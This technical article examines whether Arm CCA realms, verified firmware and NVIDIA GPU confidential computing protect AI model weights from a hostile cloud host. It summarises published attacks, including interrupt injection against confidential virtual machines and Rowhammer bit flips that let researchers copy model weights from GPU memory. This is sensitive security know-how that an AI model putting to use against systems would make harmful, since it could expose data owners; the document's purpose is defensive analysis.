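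Spoq2's automation also adds to what a reader must trust. Coq checked the 2022 security proof, whereas Spoq2 relies on Z3 and 9,000 lines of its own checking code. To save time, the checker drops a question when it finds that private data could not affect the answer. This and other simplifications removed 73% of the proof goals for the RMM. A bug in the checker could therefore hide a path that sends weights to the host.

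TF-RMM's *Change-log and Release notes* records two changes that restrict what the compiler can do. Version 0.5.0 added a setting to stop it from using SVE instructions, which work on large vector registers. A realm may have weights in those registers mid-calculation, so firmware that used them unexpectedly could damage or expose the data. Version 0.7.0 turned off an optimisation that can delete a programmer's checks for invalid pointers. Neither entry reports a leak, but a person reading the C code would not have seen either problem.

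Even the meaning of C is uncertain in places. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out in *Escaping the Quicksand* that one stage of the GCC compiler assumes it matters where a pointer came from, while a later stage treats pointers as plain integers. These assumptions permit different optimisations. To prove code correct down to the machine code, researchers would need a tested definition of every language in between, and each definition has so far taken a substantial group many years.

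Converting a pointer to an integer also caused the one problem that Wu and colleagues confirmed when they rechecked the RMM with ESBMC. Their simplified version of the code treats the top 4,095 possible addresses as error codes, and CBMC missed the case where a real pointer falls in this range. CBMC also has its own parser, which accepted a fragment of the RMM that Clang rejects. Two respected tools can therefore interpret the same firmware code differently, even before they check whether it is secure.

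### Code that nobody verified

The 2022 proof works by induction and assumes that the real and ideal machines match when the computer starts. About 600 lines of unverified assembly code, 500 of them in the root monitor, must establish this match. If this code left a granule labelled as normal memory while the RMM treated it as part of the realm world, the induction would start from a false premise, and the host could read any weights that the RMM later put there.

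Li and colleagues also left the cryptographic library, which the RMM needs for attestation, out of their proof. The RMM computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of what the host loads into a new realm, and includes it in the statement that the company checks before releasing its decryption key. If the library computed hashes or signatures wrongly, the host might pass off an altered server as the approved one. The company would then send the key to the wrong realm, and the altered server could send the weights out even though the RMM isolated the realm correctly.

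An ordinary programming error in the library could do wider damage if the library ran with all the RMM's privileges. Since version 0.7.0, TF-RMM has run its attestation code and random number generator as separate programs with fewer privileges. This should help contain a crash or a stray write, but it doesn't protect an owner who has accepted a false signature.

### Which version is running

A cloud provider installing TF-RMM today would probably choose a newer version than the one with the proof. Yang and colleagues verified version 0.3.0, five releases before 0.8.0. Version 0.8.0 adds direct assignment of devices to realms, separate memory encryption contexts, and planes, which divide a realm into isolated parts. The 2026 study also combines two pieces of firmware that weren't released as a pair, since the project tested TF-A 2.13 with TF-RMM 0.7.0.

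In *More Granular, Less Trust*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that the RMM has 33,000 lines, six times as many as Yang and colleagues verified. Different ways of counting may explain some of the gap, but new features account for at least part of it. If one of those features let the host map a granule that a realm was still using, the proof about version 0.3.0 would not protect a realm running on version 0.8.0.

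The later releases also changed how the RMM handles the state of a realm's addresses, which the 2026 proof only partly covers. Version 0.6.0 corrected checks on that state, and version 0.7.0 added a missing alignment check to the command that changes it. The release notes don't describe either flaw as a security hole. But this state helps determine whether the host may put a new page at an address it has emptied, so a serious mistake in handling it could let the host swap in different weights.

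Somebody could run Spoq2 again on the new code, but they would first have to change the property being proved. The existing property treats a realm as a single party and cannot express the isolation of one plane from another. The new property would also have to let a realm share memory with a device it has accepted, while still keeping out other devices.

Fuzzing, which sends a program large numbers of automatically generated requests and watches for crashes, can reach new code sooner than a proof can. In *TF RMM Fuzzing*, Miraglia, Ismayilov and Mathew (2026) describe a fuzzer for the commands that a host sends to TF-RMM. It doesn't yet cover requests from realms, and it runs on a software substitute that doesn't reproduce the hardware accurately. They also warn that "Coverage is not proof of correctness".

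### Whether the written property is the right one

The ideal machine has no clock, power supply or removable memory modules, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks that use them. Li and colleagues also leave it to other defences to stop software that induces hardware errors. The physical attacks they exclude are those on memory, "such as cold boot attacks, live probing, or replay".

| Outside the 2022 proof | What could happen to the model |
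|---|---|
| Side channels | Timing or patterns of memory access could reveal something about the weights or a prompt. |
| Errors induced by software | A flipped bit could change a weight or redirect an entry in the realm's page tables. |
| Physical attacks on memory | Someone could read the memory modules or put back their old contents. |
| Attacks on availability | The host could stop the server, though this would not reveal the weights. |

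The specification can also be wrong. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue that prose descriptions of complex systems are almost always ambiguous and incomplete, and often inconsistent, because nobody can run tests against prose. The July 2024 release notes for Arm's *Realm Management Monitor specification* (2024) list clarifications and defects. One fix adds a missing success condition to the command that lets the host read an entry in a realm's page tables. Another corrects the wording of the procedure for filling a new realm's memory.

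A missing condition matters because Arm generates its test programs for CBMC from the specification. If the specification omits what a command must return, CBMC can't check the result, and the code passes. TF-RMM 0.6.0 separately fixed the same page table command, which had been returning one incorrect value.

Arm's HOL4 proof (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) shows that the specified commands preserve the rules about who owns each granule. A command could follow those rules and still have an incomplete description of what it returns, and the proof would not necessarily expose that gap. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Arm CCA's Formally Verified Specification* (Choi et al., March 2026) addresses this kind of problem. A single formal document may not prevent it. Alglave (2026), who works at Arm, argues that some aspects of a specification can't necessarily come from one formal source, and that engineers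 should test the prose and connect it to the formal parts.

How much a specification error matters to a model's owner depends on where the error is. An incorrect error code may only crash the host's software, but a rule that allowed the RMM to return a granule before wiping it would expose 2,048 weights, and code that followed that rule would pass every check.

### The realm has to keep its own secrets

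Li and colleagues assume that a virtual machine does not reveal its own data, "whether on purpose or by accident". They therefore take for granted that nearly all the software that handles the weights will not leak them by accident.

Liu and colleagues count at least 26 million lines of code in the operating system inside a realm, assuming it runs Linux. That is more than 4,000 times the amount of RMM code that Yang and colleagues verified. Any one machine uses only part of Linux, since much of the code supports hardware it doesn't have, but the figure leaves out the inference server and its libraries. The realm's kernel can reach all of the realm's memory, so some kernel bugs can expose the whole model.

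The host has many chances to trigger such a bug, because it provides virtual disks and network cards, delivers their interrupts, and answers the realm's calls to the hypervisor. The firmware proofs allow for a host that sends arbitrary values, but they show only that the RMM handles them correctly. Suppose a driver in the realm asks a virtual disk for the length of a block of data, and the host returns a false value. If the driver uses that value without checking it, it might copy too much memory into a shared buffer, including some of the weights. The theorem would still hold, because the realm itself would have exposed the data.

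The RMM would not raise an alarm. Qu and colleagues note that Arm's standard commands for managing realms include none for monitoring what happens inside them.

One response is to trust less of the software in a virtual machine. Liu and colleagues built CCAegis, which uses several granule protection tables to hide sensitive data from most of a program and from its operating system. A developer marks where a secret enters the program and where it stops being secret. The compiler finds the functions that handle the secret, and only those functions run with a table that gives access to it. In tests on five applications, CCAegis protected 11% to 35% of the code, and the programs took 1.01 to 1.43 times as long to run.

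This works well for an encryption key, which few functions need to access. It would be harder to apply to weights, because every layer of the model calculates with them and they must also reach the GPU. CCAegis could more easily protect the key that decrypts the weights file, but the weights would still be in ordinary private memory after decryption.

### False interrupts and false replies

Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 how much a host can do with interrupts alone. An interrupt makes a processor stop what it is doing and run a part of the operating system called a handler. AMD and Intel processors give every interrupt a number, and the same set of numbers includes errors and an old method programs use to ask the operating system for a service.

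In *Heckler*, Schlüter and colleagues had the hypervisor inject the interrupt number for an old method that programs use to make requests to the kernel. The kernel in the confidential virtual machine responded as if the running program had made a request, and put the result in one of the program's registers. With the right timing, this changed the outcome of a password check, which let the researchers get past authentication in OpenSSH, a remote login program, and sudo, which grants administrator rights. The attack worked on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. An intruder who logs in to a model server with administrator rights can copy the weights, because memory encryption doesn't block access from inside the virtual machine.

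A second attack from the same group, *WeSee*, worked only on AMD SEV-SNP. AMD processors raise a special exception when a confidential virtual machine needs the hypervisor's help, and the exception's handler copies data between the two. The researchers injected this exception when the virtual machine had not asked for help. By choosing the moment and supplying false replies, they could read and write kernel memory, which they used to steal encryption keys and open an administrator's command line. Linux developers responded to the two attacks by restricting the old request method and checking that an exception matches the instruction that should have caused it.

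Neither attack seems to carry over directly to Arm. A program on an Arm processor uses a dedicated instruction to request a service from its operating system. That instruction enters the kernel by a different route from a device interrupt, so a host can't make an injected interrupt look like a request from the program. Arm also has no equivalent of AMD's exception. When a realm does something that needs outside help, the processor passes control to the RMM, which controls what the host can see.

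A host can still send a realm an interrupt that no device raised, or reply falsely when the realm accesses an emulated device. The host can reply with a value or report that the access failed. TF-RMM 0.5.0 corrected the code so that a host cannot request both at once, but the realm's driver still has to handle false replies.

Planes might eventually offer some protection. TF-RMM 0.8.0 can transfer control of interrupts between the planes of a realm, so a customer could put a program in one plane to check interrupts before they reach the full operating system in another. The customer would have to trust that program too, though it could be small enough to verify.

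## Can a device read a realm's memory directly?

A host can fake device interrupts, and it also controls real network cards, disk controllers and accelerators, which read and write memory by direct memory access (DMA). The driver gives the device an address and a length, and the device transfers the data while the processor does other work.

The processor's page tables translate only the addresses used by software running on it, so they play no part when a device accesses memory directly. On a server with no other protection, a host could give a network card the address of a granule of weights and have the card send the contents to another machine. The model server would not detect this, because reading memory leaves it unchanged.

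### From the device's request to a fault

Arm servers put a System Memory Management Unit (SMMU) between devices and memory. AMD and Intel call theirs an IOMMU. Suppose a host wants to read granule p, which holds some of a realm's weights:

1. The host enters p in the SMMU's translation tables for a network card and tells the card to read the matching address.
2. The card sends a read request with its stream ID, a number that identifies the device.
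3. The SMMU uses the stream ID to find the card's tables and translates the address to p. This succeeds, because the host wrote the tables.
4. The SMMU looks up p in the granule protection table. The request counts as coming from the normal world, but p belongs to the realm world.
5. The SMMU raises a fault, and the request never reaches the memory.

The same check stops the host from using the card to overwrite a weight. *PORTAL* (Sang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that only the root world can reach the SMMU registers that control the check, including the one that holds the table's location. The host can choose how a device's addresses translate, but it cannot turn off the check that follows. The SMMU caches the results of earlier checks, so the firmware has to clear them when a granule changes worlds.

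### What the chip maker has to get right

The 2022 proof supports only part of step 4. It shows that the table labels p correctly, but a correct table doesn't stop a device whose requests are never checked. Arm CCA requires the check for every component that can issue a memory request. Whether a particular chip complies depends on its wiring, which a proof about C code can't establish. Researchers usually assume compliance. For example, *DEVLORE* (Bertschi, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the chip maker has connected every device according to the specification and without bugs.

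If a designer connected one device to memory by a path that skips the check, the device's requests would reach p even though the table was correct and the proof valid. Memory encryption might still keep the device from reading the weights. Arm requires at least separate encryption for each world, so a request marked as normal should return scrambled data. The device could still overwrite the weights, because Arm does not require integrity protection. A component that could mark its own requests as realm or root would probably get the weights in readable form.

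Debug ports are a worry because engineers build them to look inside a running chip. Arm groups them with other features that could break the guarantee, such as manufacturing test wiring, error recovery and power management. Its rules allow external debugging only after a full system reset, which must erase whatever the realms had in memory or make it unusable. The machine's attestation must also show that debugging is on. A technician who enabled the port on a running server would therefore lose the weights, and the model's owner could refuse to send them again.

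These rules put a separate security processor in charge of debug access. Arm strongly recommends such a processor but doesn't require one, even though the rest of its security model assumes that the chip has it. Arm also only recommends that chip makers permanently disable debugging on the small trusted processors elsewhere on the chip. An owner therefore needs to know how a chip handles debugging, as well as whether it supports realms.

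An emulator can't show whether a device can read a realm's memory directly on a real chip, because it doesn't reproduce any unintended connections in the chip's wiring. In a later version of their work on *Devlore*, Bertschi, Sridhara and colleagues (2026) used a simulated device on Arm's emulator to attempt forbidden accesses to another device's registers, and the granule protection check blocked the attempts. This is useful evidence that the design works as intended.

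### Passing data through shared memory

If a realm can't give devices access to its private memory, it has to exchange data with them through a bounce buffer in normal memory, which the host can also access. To send data, the realm encrypts it in private memory and copies the result into the buffer, where the device reads it. Incoming data takes the same route in reverse.

The host can also write to the buffer, so the encryption has to reveal tampering as well as hide the contents. A disk or network card can pass the data on without decrypting it. But a GPU has to calculate with the weights, so it needs its own keys and encryption hardware, which many simpler devices lack.

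The extra copying and encryption can be slow. Slides for a 2024 conference talk, published by USENIX, give a speed of about 4 GB per second for bounce buffers between an Intel TDX machine and an NVIDIA H100. The slides set this against 256 GB per second for version 6 of PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for cards in a server. A fairer comparison is with PCIe 5, which the H100 uses and which carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. The approximate times for the example model are:

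| Data | Size | At 4 GB/s | At 64 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 GB | 35 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| KV cache for 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 0.8 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| The same 10,000 tokens as input, at 4 bytes each | 40 KB | 0.01 milliseconds | under 0.001 milliseconds |

The 35 seconds matter little to a server that loads its weights once and then runs for weeks. Prompts are too small for the transfer speed to matter. Speed matters more when moving KV caches between the GPU and the processor's memory, because a busy server may do this constantly and a user may be waiting.

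Encrypted transfers can cause a much greater slowdown in programs that exchange a lot of data and do little work on it. In *ACAI* (2023), Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues connected GPUs and programmable chips to realms. Encrypted transfers added an average of 49 times the normal running time to their test programs, while direct access to protected memory added 0.7 times. Communication between two realms is also slow when it goes through memory that the host can read. *CAEC* (2025), by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, lets realms share memory that the host can't read, which cut the processor cycles for such communication by a factor of up to 209.

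### Letting a device in

The alternative is to let an approved device through the check. The device then joins the trusted computing base, since it can read whatever part of the realm's memory the firmware opens to it. Before agreeing, a realm needs to know what the device is and what firmware it runs. It also needs some assurance that nobody can listen in on the connection or change the device's settings afterwards. Three industry standards and an Arm extension cover these needs:

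| Standard | What it does | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) | The device proves its identity with a certificate, reports signed measurements of its firmware and agrees on encryption keys. | The host substitutes a fake or altered device. |
| PCIe IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) | The processor and the device encrypt and authenticate the traffic between them. | Someone reads or changes the traffic with an interposer, a small circuit placed between the card and its slot. |
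| TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) | The device locks its configuration while a confidential virtual machine uses it. | The host changes the settings after the realm has checked them. |
| RME-DA (Arm's device assignment extension) | The SMMU can treat an approved device's requests as coming from the realm world. | The host or an unapproved device uses the same opening. |

The device must lock its configuration before the realm opens its memory. Otherwise, the host could wait for the realm to approve the device and then change where the device sends its results.

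TF-RMM's manual, *Realm Management Monitor* (2026), lists what version 0.8.0 provides for this. The RMM retrieves the device's certificate and measurements over SPDM and handles the keys for the encrypted link. The root monitor installs those keys at the processor's end of the link. The RMM then carries out the TDISP steps and stores the device's report about its interface for the realm to examine. The SPDM code, like the attestation code, runs as a separate program with fewer privileges.

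A signed measurement identifies a device's firmware but does not show that the firmware is safe. A genuine GPU with a bug in its approved firmware would pass every step and could still leak the weights. Sang and colleagues also rely on whoever verifies the realm's attestation to notice if a device has debugging turned on or runs vulnerable firmware.

### How far the support has come

Device assignment was still unfinished in April 2026, the date of the manual. TF-RMM 0.8.0 follows a draft of the specification, Alpha 12, although the notes for the previous release already refer to Alpha 13. The project describes some of the newest features as restricted or experimental and plans to harden device assignment further. Version 0.8.0 also fixed mistakes in how the new code locked data, moved devices between states, used random numbers and checked the length of keys. The last two are worrying in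 code that sets up encryption, though the manual doesn't say that any of these mistakes exposed data.

Linux needs changes too. Version 6.19, released in early 2026, added a common framework for authenticating PCIe devices and encrypting their links, and AMD's processors were the first to use it. The framework did not cover handing a device over to a confidential virtual machine, which was left for later. Arm support is further behind, because standard Linux still lacks the basic realm commands on NVIDIA's list of patches for Vera.

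In December 2025 the PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, disclosed three flaws in IDE, the standard for encrypting PCIe links (CVE-2025-9612, CVE-2025-9613 and CVE-2025-9614). All three could make a receiver accept old or incorrect data over an encrypted link. An attacker would need to interfere with the traffic, which rules out most outsiders but not a data centre's own technicians. Devices that followed the standard could still have the flaws, so testing a product against the specification would not necessarily have revealed them.

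### Three research designs

The original Arm CCA hardware treats every device request as coming from the normal world. ACAI and the 2024 version of Devlore let devices access realm memory without hardware changes by using two granule protection tables. The processor's table marks the realm's memory as realm memory, which blocks the host from accessing it. The SMMU's table marks the same memory as normal memory so that devices can use it.

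On its own, the second table would let in every device, including those the host controls. Both designs therefore take control of the SMMU's settings away from the host and use the SMMU's translation tables to limit each device to the realm that accepted it. Devlore copies the realm's stage 2 tables to the SMMU and keeps the two sets synchronized. If they differed, the realm and its GPU could use the same address for different pages, and the GPU might calculate with the wrong weights.

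PORTAL gives a device access to less memory than Devlore's 2024 version, in which an accepted device can reach all of a realm's memory, including any encryption keys stored there. PORTAL limits the device to a region that the realm has set aside for it, and labels that region as root memory for everything else. It also puts the code that manages the SMMU in a special realm, where a bug would do less harm than in the RMM or the root monitor.

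PORTAL adds 1,660 lines of code, including 784 in the RMM, the most sensitive firmware. Those 784 lines equal about 14% of the RMM version that Yang and colleagues verified. In tests by Sang and colleagues, six GPU programs ran 1.07 to 9.07 times as fast with PORTAL as with encrypted shared memory. The largest gain was in a temperature simulation, which took 24 milliseconds instead of 217. The encryption ran in software, and they acknowledge that encryption hardware would narrow the gap. Setting PORTAL up added a one-time overhead of 9.8%.

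PORTAL is designed for phones, cars and similar products whose memory is inside the chip package. It leaves the shared region unencrypted and assumes that nobody can tap the connections, an assumption that doesn't fit a cloud server with removable memory modules. PORTAL also identifies a device by its fixed physical address, which works for a GPU built into the chip but not for a card that someone can swap.

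The 2026 version of Devlore reuses the memory isolation from the earlier designs and addresses false interrupts from the host. The Linux driver for one Qualcomm Wi-Fi chip treats an interrupt as the signal that the chip's firmware is ready, so a false interrupt could make a realm start using the chip too early. The driver for Arm's Mali GPUs is safer because it first reads a status register on the GPU, which the host can't change once the register belongs to the realm.

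Devlore makes the root monitor record each real interrupt from a protected device. When the host requests delivery of an interrupt, the RMM looks for a matching record and checks that no higher-priority interrupt is waiting. In a test on the emulator, Devlore rejected all 10,000 false interrupts. On a real board, it added at most 1% overhead under a constant stream of interrupts and 0.06% in ordinary graphics tests.

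Devlore requires changes to 3,054 lines in the root monitor and 1,188 in the RMM. That is a lot of code to change without a proof, about as much as the whole firmware that Li and colleagues verified in 2022.

Nobody has run any of these designs on a processor with realms. The 2024 version of Devlore ran only on Arm's emulator, and its reported overheads, about 26% for a keyboard and 50% for DMA, are based on instruction counts, not measured times. The other studies used an emulator to test whether the design worked and an older Arm board to estimate its speed. New server chips may not change this soon. In slides from early 2026, Bertschi (2026) asks whether the chipmakers will publish documentation and let researchers install modified firmware, which all three designs need.

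### A proof that includes the SMMU

SeKVM, the Linux hypervisor in which Yang and colleagues later found two bugs, runs on Arm processors without a granule protection table, so it has to prevent bad translations of device addresses instead of blocking the requests that follow. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, split the hypervisor into a small trusted core and a large untrusted part. The core controls the SMMU's tables, and the untrusted part can change them only through the core.

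Suppose the untrusted part leaves page p in a network card's tables and then offers p to a virtual machine that will load weights into it. The core searches the tables of every device belonging to the untrusted part or to another virtual machine, finds p, and refuses the offer. On a server with realms, the host can leave p in the card's tables because the granule protection check will block the card from accessing it.

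SeKVM's proof covers the code that makes these decisions about devices, and nine of the core's layers deal with the SMMU. The original realm design avoids much of that work by relying on the hardware check. Device assignment makes the work necessary again, because the RMM must ensure that an approved GPU reaches only the realm that accepted it. A proof of TF-RMM with devices would need to cover the SMMU's tables, as SeKVM's does. It would still not cover a device wired around the SMMU because, like SeKVM's proof, it would assume that the hardware has no bugs.

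## What protects the model once it is on the GPU?

The proofs about realms cover memory attached to the processor. A model server does almost all its calculations on the GPU, which has its own memory. The realm proofs therefore don't cover the weights, activations and KV cache most of the time, and their safety depends on protections that NVIDIA built into the GPU.

NVIDIA introduced these protections with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The researchers tested an H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, not to an Arm realm. The GPU's confidential mode depends on the virtual machine, which configures the GPU and holds the weights before they reach it. An intruder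 who takes over the virtual machine therefore gets the model too.

### From start-up to the first weights

The GPU contains several small processors that run NVIDIA's firmware. Gu and colleagues pieced together what happens when a confidential virtual machine starts using an H100:

1. Code built into the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of a small security processor. On some boards, a separate chip checks it as well.
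2. The security processor checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU, and starts it.
3. The GPU System Processor and the driver in the virtual machine use SPDM to agree on a shared secret.
4. The GPU sends a signed report containing 64 measurements. The virtual machine compares them with NVIDIA's reference values before it marks the GPU as ready for work.

The driver derives 44 keys from the shared secret, and 32 of them are for the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move large amounts of data. Each direction has its own keys, and a counter changes the encryption of every message, so the host can't record a message and send it again later.

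To load weights, the virtual machine sends them encrypted through a bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. *PipeLLM* (2024) points out that this encryption is separate from the encryption of the virtual machine's memory. The server can't pass on the ciphertext in its memory modules, so it has to encrypt every weight again for the transfer.

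In normal mode, the host can read the GPU's memory and control registers through address ranges on the PCIe connection. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected region of memory and from most registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register blocking by reading the whole 16 MB range, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That still leaves 1,042 readable fields, and NVIDIA publishes no specification explaining everything they reveal.

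The GPU also stops a program's calculations from reading or writing any memory outside the protected region once the program has used that region. Data bound for the virtual machine leaves the region through the copy engines or the GPU System Processor, which encrypt it first. A bug in the model's GPU code therefore shouldn't be able to write weights straight into a buffer that the host can read, though a bug in a realm's software could.

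### What each generation encrypts

Weights in the protected region are unencrypted because, as Gu and colleagues explain, the GPU needs plaintext in its memory to calculate with it. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU. A technician can't pull out a module and read it elsewhere, as they could with a server's main memory. They would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes this kind of attack from what its design protects against.

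Some accounts describe stronger protection. Wang and Oswald list memory encryption among Hopper's features. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that weights stay encrypted in the memory of Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. But its detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the PCIe connection, the command channel and the links between GPUs. Until NVIDIA documents otherwise, a model's owner should assume that only the firewall and the packaging protect weights in GPU memory.

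| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers |
| In GPU memory | Readable, but the host has no access | No good evidence of encryption; the host has no access |
| Between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Neither study tested Rubin, the newer generation that NVIDIA pairs with its Vera processor.

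The example model needs at least two H100s, so the missing encryption between Hopper GPUs matters. NVIDIA's first confidential computing software didn't let a virtual machine use more than one GPU. A later mode, Protected PCIe, does, but it encrypts only the traffic over PCIe. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, unencrypted for speed.

A rough calculation shows how much crosses those links. Assume that each of the model's 80 layers represents a token with 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each, and that the GPUs combine their results twice per layer:

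2 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 2,621,440 bytes, or 2.5 MB per token.

The links inside the server carry activations, which can reveal the prompt, while the weights mostly stay on the GPU. To read the activations, an attacker would need to tap those links or control the switches that connect them. This is much harder than reading a bounce buffer but may be possible for the company that owns the building.

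Blackwell encrypts this traffic, and running the model on a single larger GPU can avoid it. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, enough for the example model and a KV cache of up to about 130,000 tokens.

NVIDIA also designed Blackwell to use the device assignment standards, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver release 590 still used bounce buffers for both generations.

### What the host can still see

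Gu and colleagues found six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the H100, and checked what a hostile host could learn or change on each:

| What passes | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can see lengths and queue positions. It may be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. |
| Transfers handled by the GPU System Processor | The contents are encrypted, but the time a transfer takes gives away something about its size. |
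| Reports of memory errors | The contents are encrypted, but the host can see when a new report arrives. |
| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | The host can read and change some queue pointers, though signatures should stop it from inserting commands of its own. |
| Orders to wipe GPU memory | The host can read the orders and forge the signal that a wipe has finished. |
| Weights, prompts and the programs that use them | Unknown, because the software is closed. |

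None of these findings lets the host read a weight or a prompt. A forged wiping signal, for example, might mislead the driver, but the unwiped data would still be behind the firewall. But the visible details do reveal what the GPU is doing. The length of a command can identify its type with high accuracy, and transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. Gu and colleagues reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue details as well as the contents.

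The last row matters most to a model's owner. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, moves the weights using mostly closed software. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and call a standard encryption library, but had to infer which data it encrypted. Asad and Grunseid later recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB while 8.25 GiB of data moved from a Blackwell GPU to a virtual machine. We would expect this if CUDA encrypts everything it transfers, though Asad and Grunseid were measuring speed and did not set out to test security.

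### What the customer takes on trust

A customer can check which firmware a GPU is running but can't read most of it. Even basic facts are uncertain, such as which of the GPU's small processors sets up confidential mode. NVIDIA named one in a conference talk and another in its patents, and Gu and colleagues couldn't settle the question from outside the chip.

The driver inside the virtual machine must also be trustworthy, because it negotiates the secret from which all the keys are derived. NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, but the CUDA software that handles the weights is available only in compiled form. A flaw in either could leak the model from inside the virtual machine.

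There is no public proof that any of these protections work, and outsiders couldn't attempt one for firmware they can't read. A proof would also be a much larger task than it was for realms. The version of the RMM that Yang and colleagues verified accepts 32 commands, whereas Gu and colleagues found codes for 1,588 types of command to the GPU's management firmware. Wang and Oswald observe that hardware protection of this kind depends on trust in the manufacturer and is difficult to prove secure.

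### How a program can flip bits in GPU memory

Encrypting the connections does not prevent errors inside the memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Rapidly activating one row many times can drain charge from the rows beside it and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker who can run a program on the GPU can therefore change data that the program is not allowed to write.

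Researchers had known about the Rowhammer effect in ordinary server memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* demonstrated it in 2025 on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. The attack produced eight bit flips in four banks (sections of the memory), enough to damage a model's weights and make it less accurate.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, April 2026) showed how to read other people's data with such flips. The GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, so flipping the right bit of an entry makes one of the attacker's addresses lead to a different page. The researchers arranged for that page to contain more of their own page table entries, which they could then rewrite to reach any part of the GPU's memory. On an A6000, they found 34 flips in six banks, and nine of those flips were in useful positions. Once they had found a suitable flip, the rest of the attack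 took less than 20 seconds.

The researchers then copied the weights of language models from an inference server on the same card. Each model had about 7 billion weights, and copying roughly 16 GB took a minute and a half. They used the copies only to identify which family of openly available models each one came from, by comparing simple statistics such as averages. They did not rebuild a working copy of a secret model, but an attacker who also knew how the server arranged the weights in memory could probably do more.

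The attack worked only with error correction off, which was the default on the A6000 machines of two cloud providers the researchers checked. Error correction stores extra bits that let the card repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. It takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the defence since July 2025, in a security notice quoted by The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

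That advice became less reassuring in August 2026, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more flips. GDDR6 memory has a defence that looks for rows under heavy use and refreshes their neighbours. Earlier attacks distracted it by activating decoy rows as often as the rows next to their target. GPUThor activates the rows that matter several times more often and still escapes the defence. With error correction off, the results were:

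| Attack | Card | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block, which is more than error correction can repair. The researchers turned on error correction for the A6000 and hammered four banks. This caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it corrected wrongly without detecting the mistake. A detected error shuts down everything on the GPU, but only after about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for a program to use a corrupted page table entry. The researchers used the undetected error to gain administrator rights on the host computer. Preparation took about four days and the attack itself less than two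 minutes.

The researchers tested the attack with error correction enabled only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable it. The experiments therefore don't support the report in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* that the attack works on all four cards with error correction enabled.

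According to a notice from OSG (2026), a group that supports shared computing for research, a driver update alone isn't enough, and NVIDIA still advises customers to keep error correction and the IOMMU on. The researchers also recommend against sharing a GPU with strangers or running untrusted programs on it.

### Why the result may not apply to an H100

The H100 and B200 use stacked HBM. Lin and colleagues wrote in *GPUBreach* that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the HBM in server GPUs, but NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect. Some HBM chips have built-in error correction, which the researchers expect to reduce the threat but not remove it.

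The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's GPU. On the A6000, the attacker could be another customer sharing the card. The confidential H100 that Gu and colleagues tested belonged to a single virtual machine, and neither another customer nor the host would have the keys to send it work. An attack would come from inside the virtual machine, for example if a company let its users run their own GPU programs alongside the model server.

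If an attacker found a way to flip bits in HBM, confidential mode might not protect the weights. The page tables would still be in GPU memory, and the encryption on the PCIe connection would not detect a change there. Confidential mode might still stop the attacker from taking over the host. GPUBreach took over the host by pointing a GPU address at the CPU's memory, but Hopper is supposed to block programs from leaving the protected region. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential mode on their attack as "Unknown".

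### How much speed confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without confidential mode on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. The loss of speed depended less on the size of the model than on the software and the number of GPUs:

| Model | GPUs | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 1 | Standard software, each GPU command sent separately | 35–39% |
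| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 1 | Preparation of the next step doesn't overlap with the current one | about 2% |
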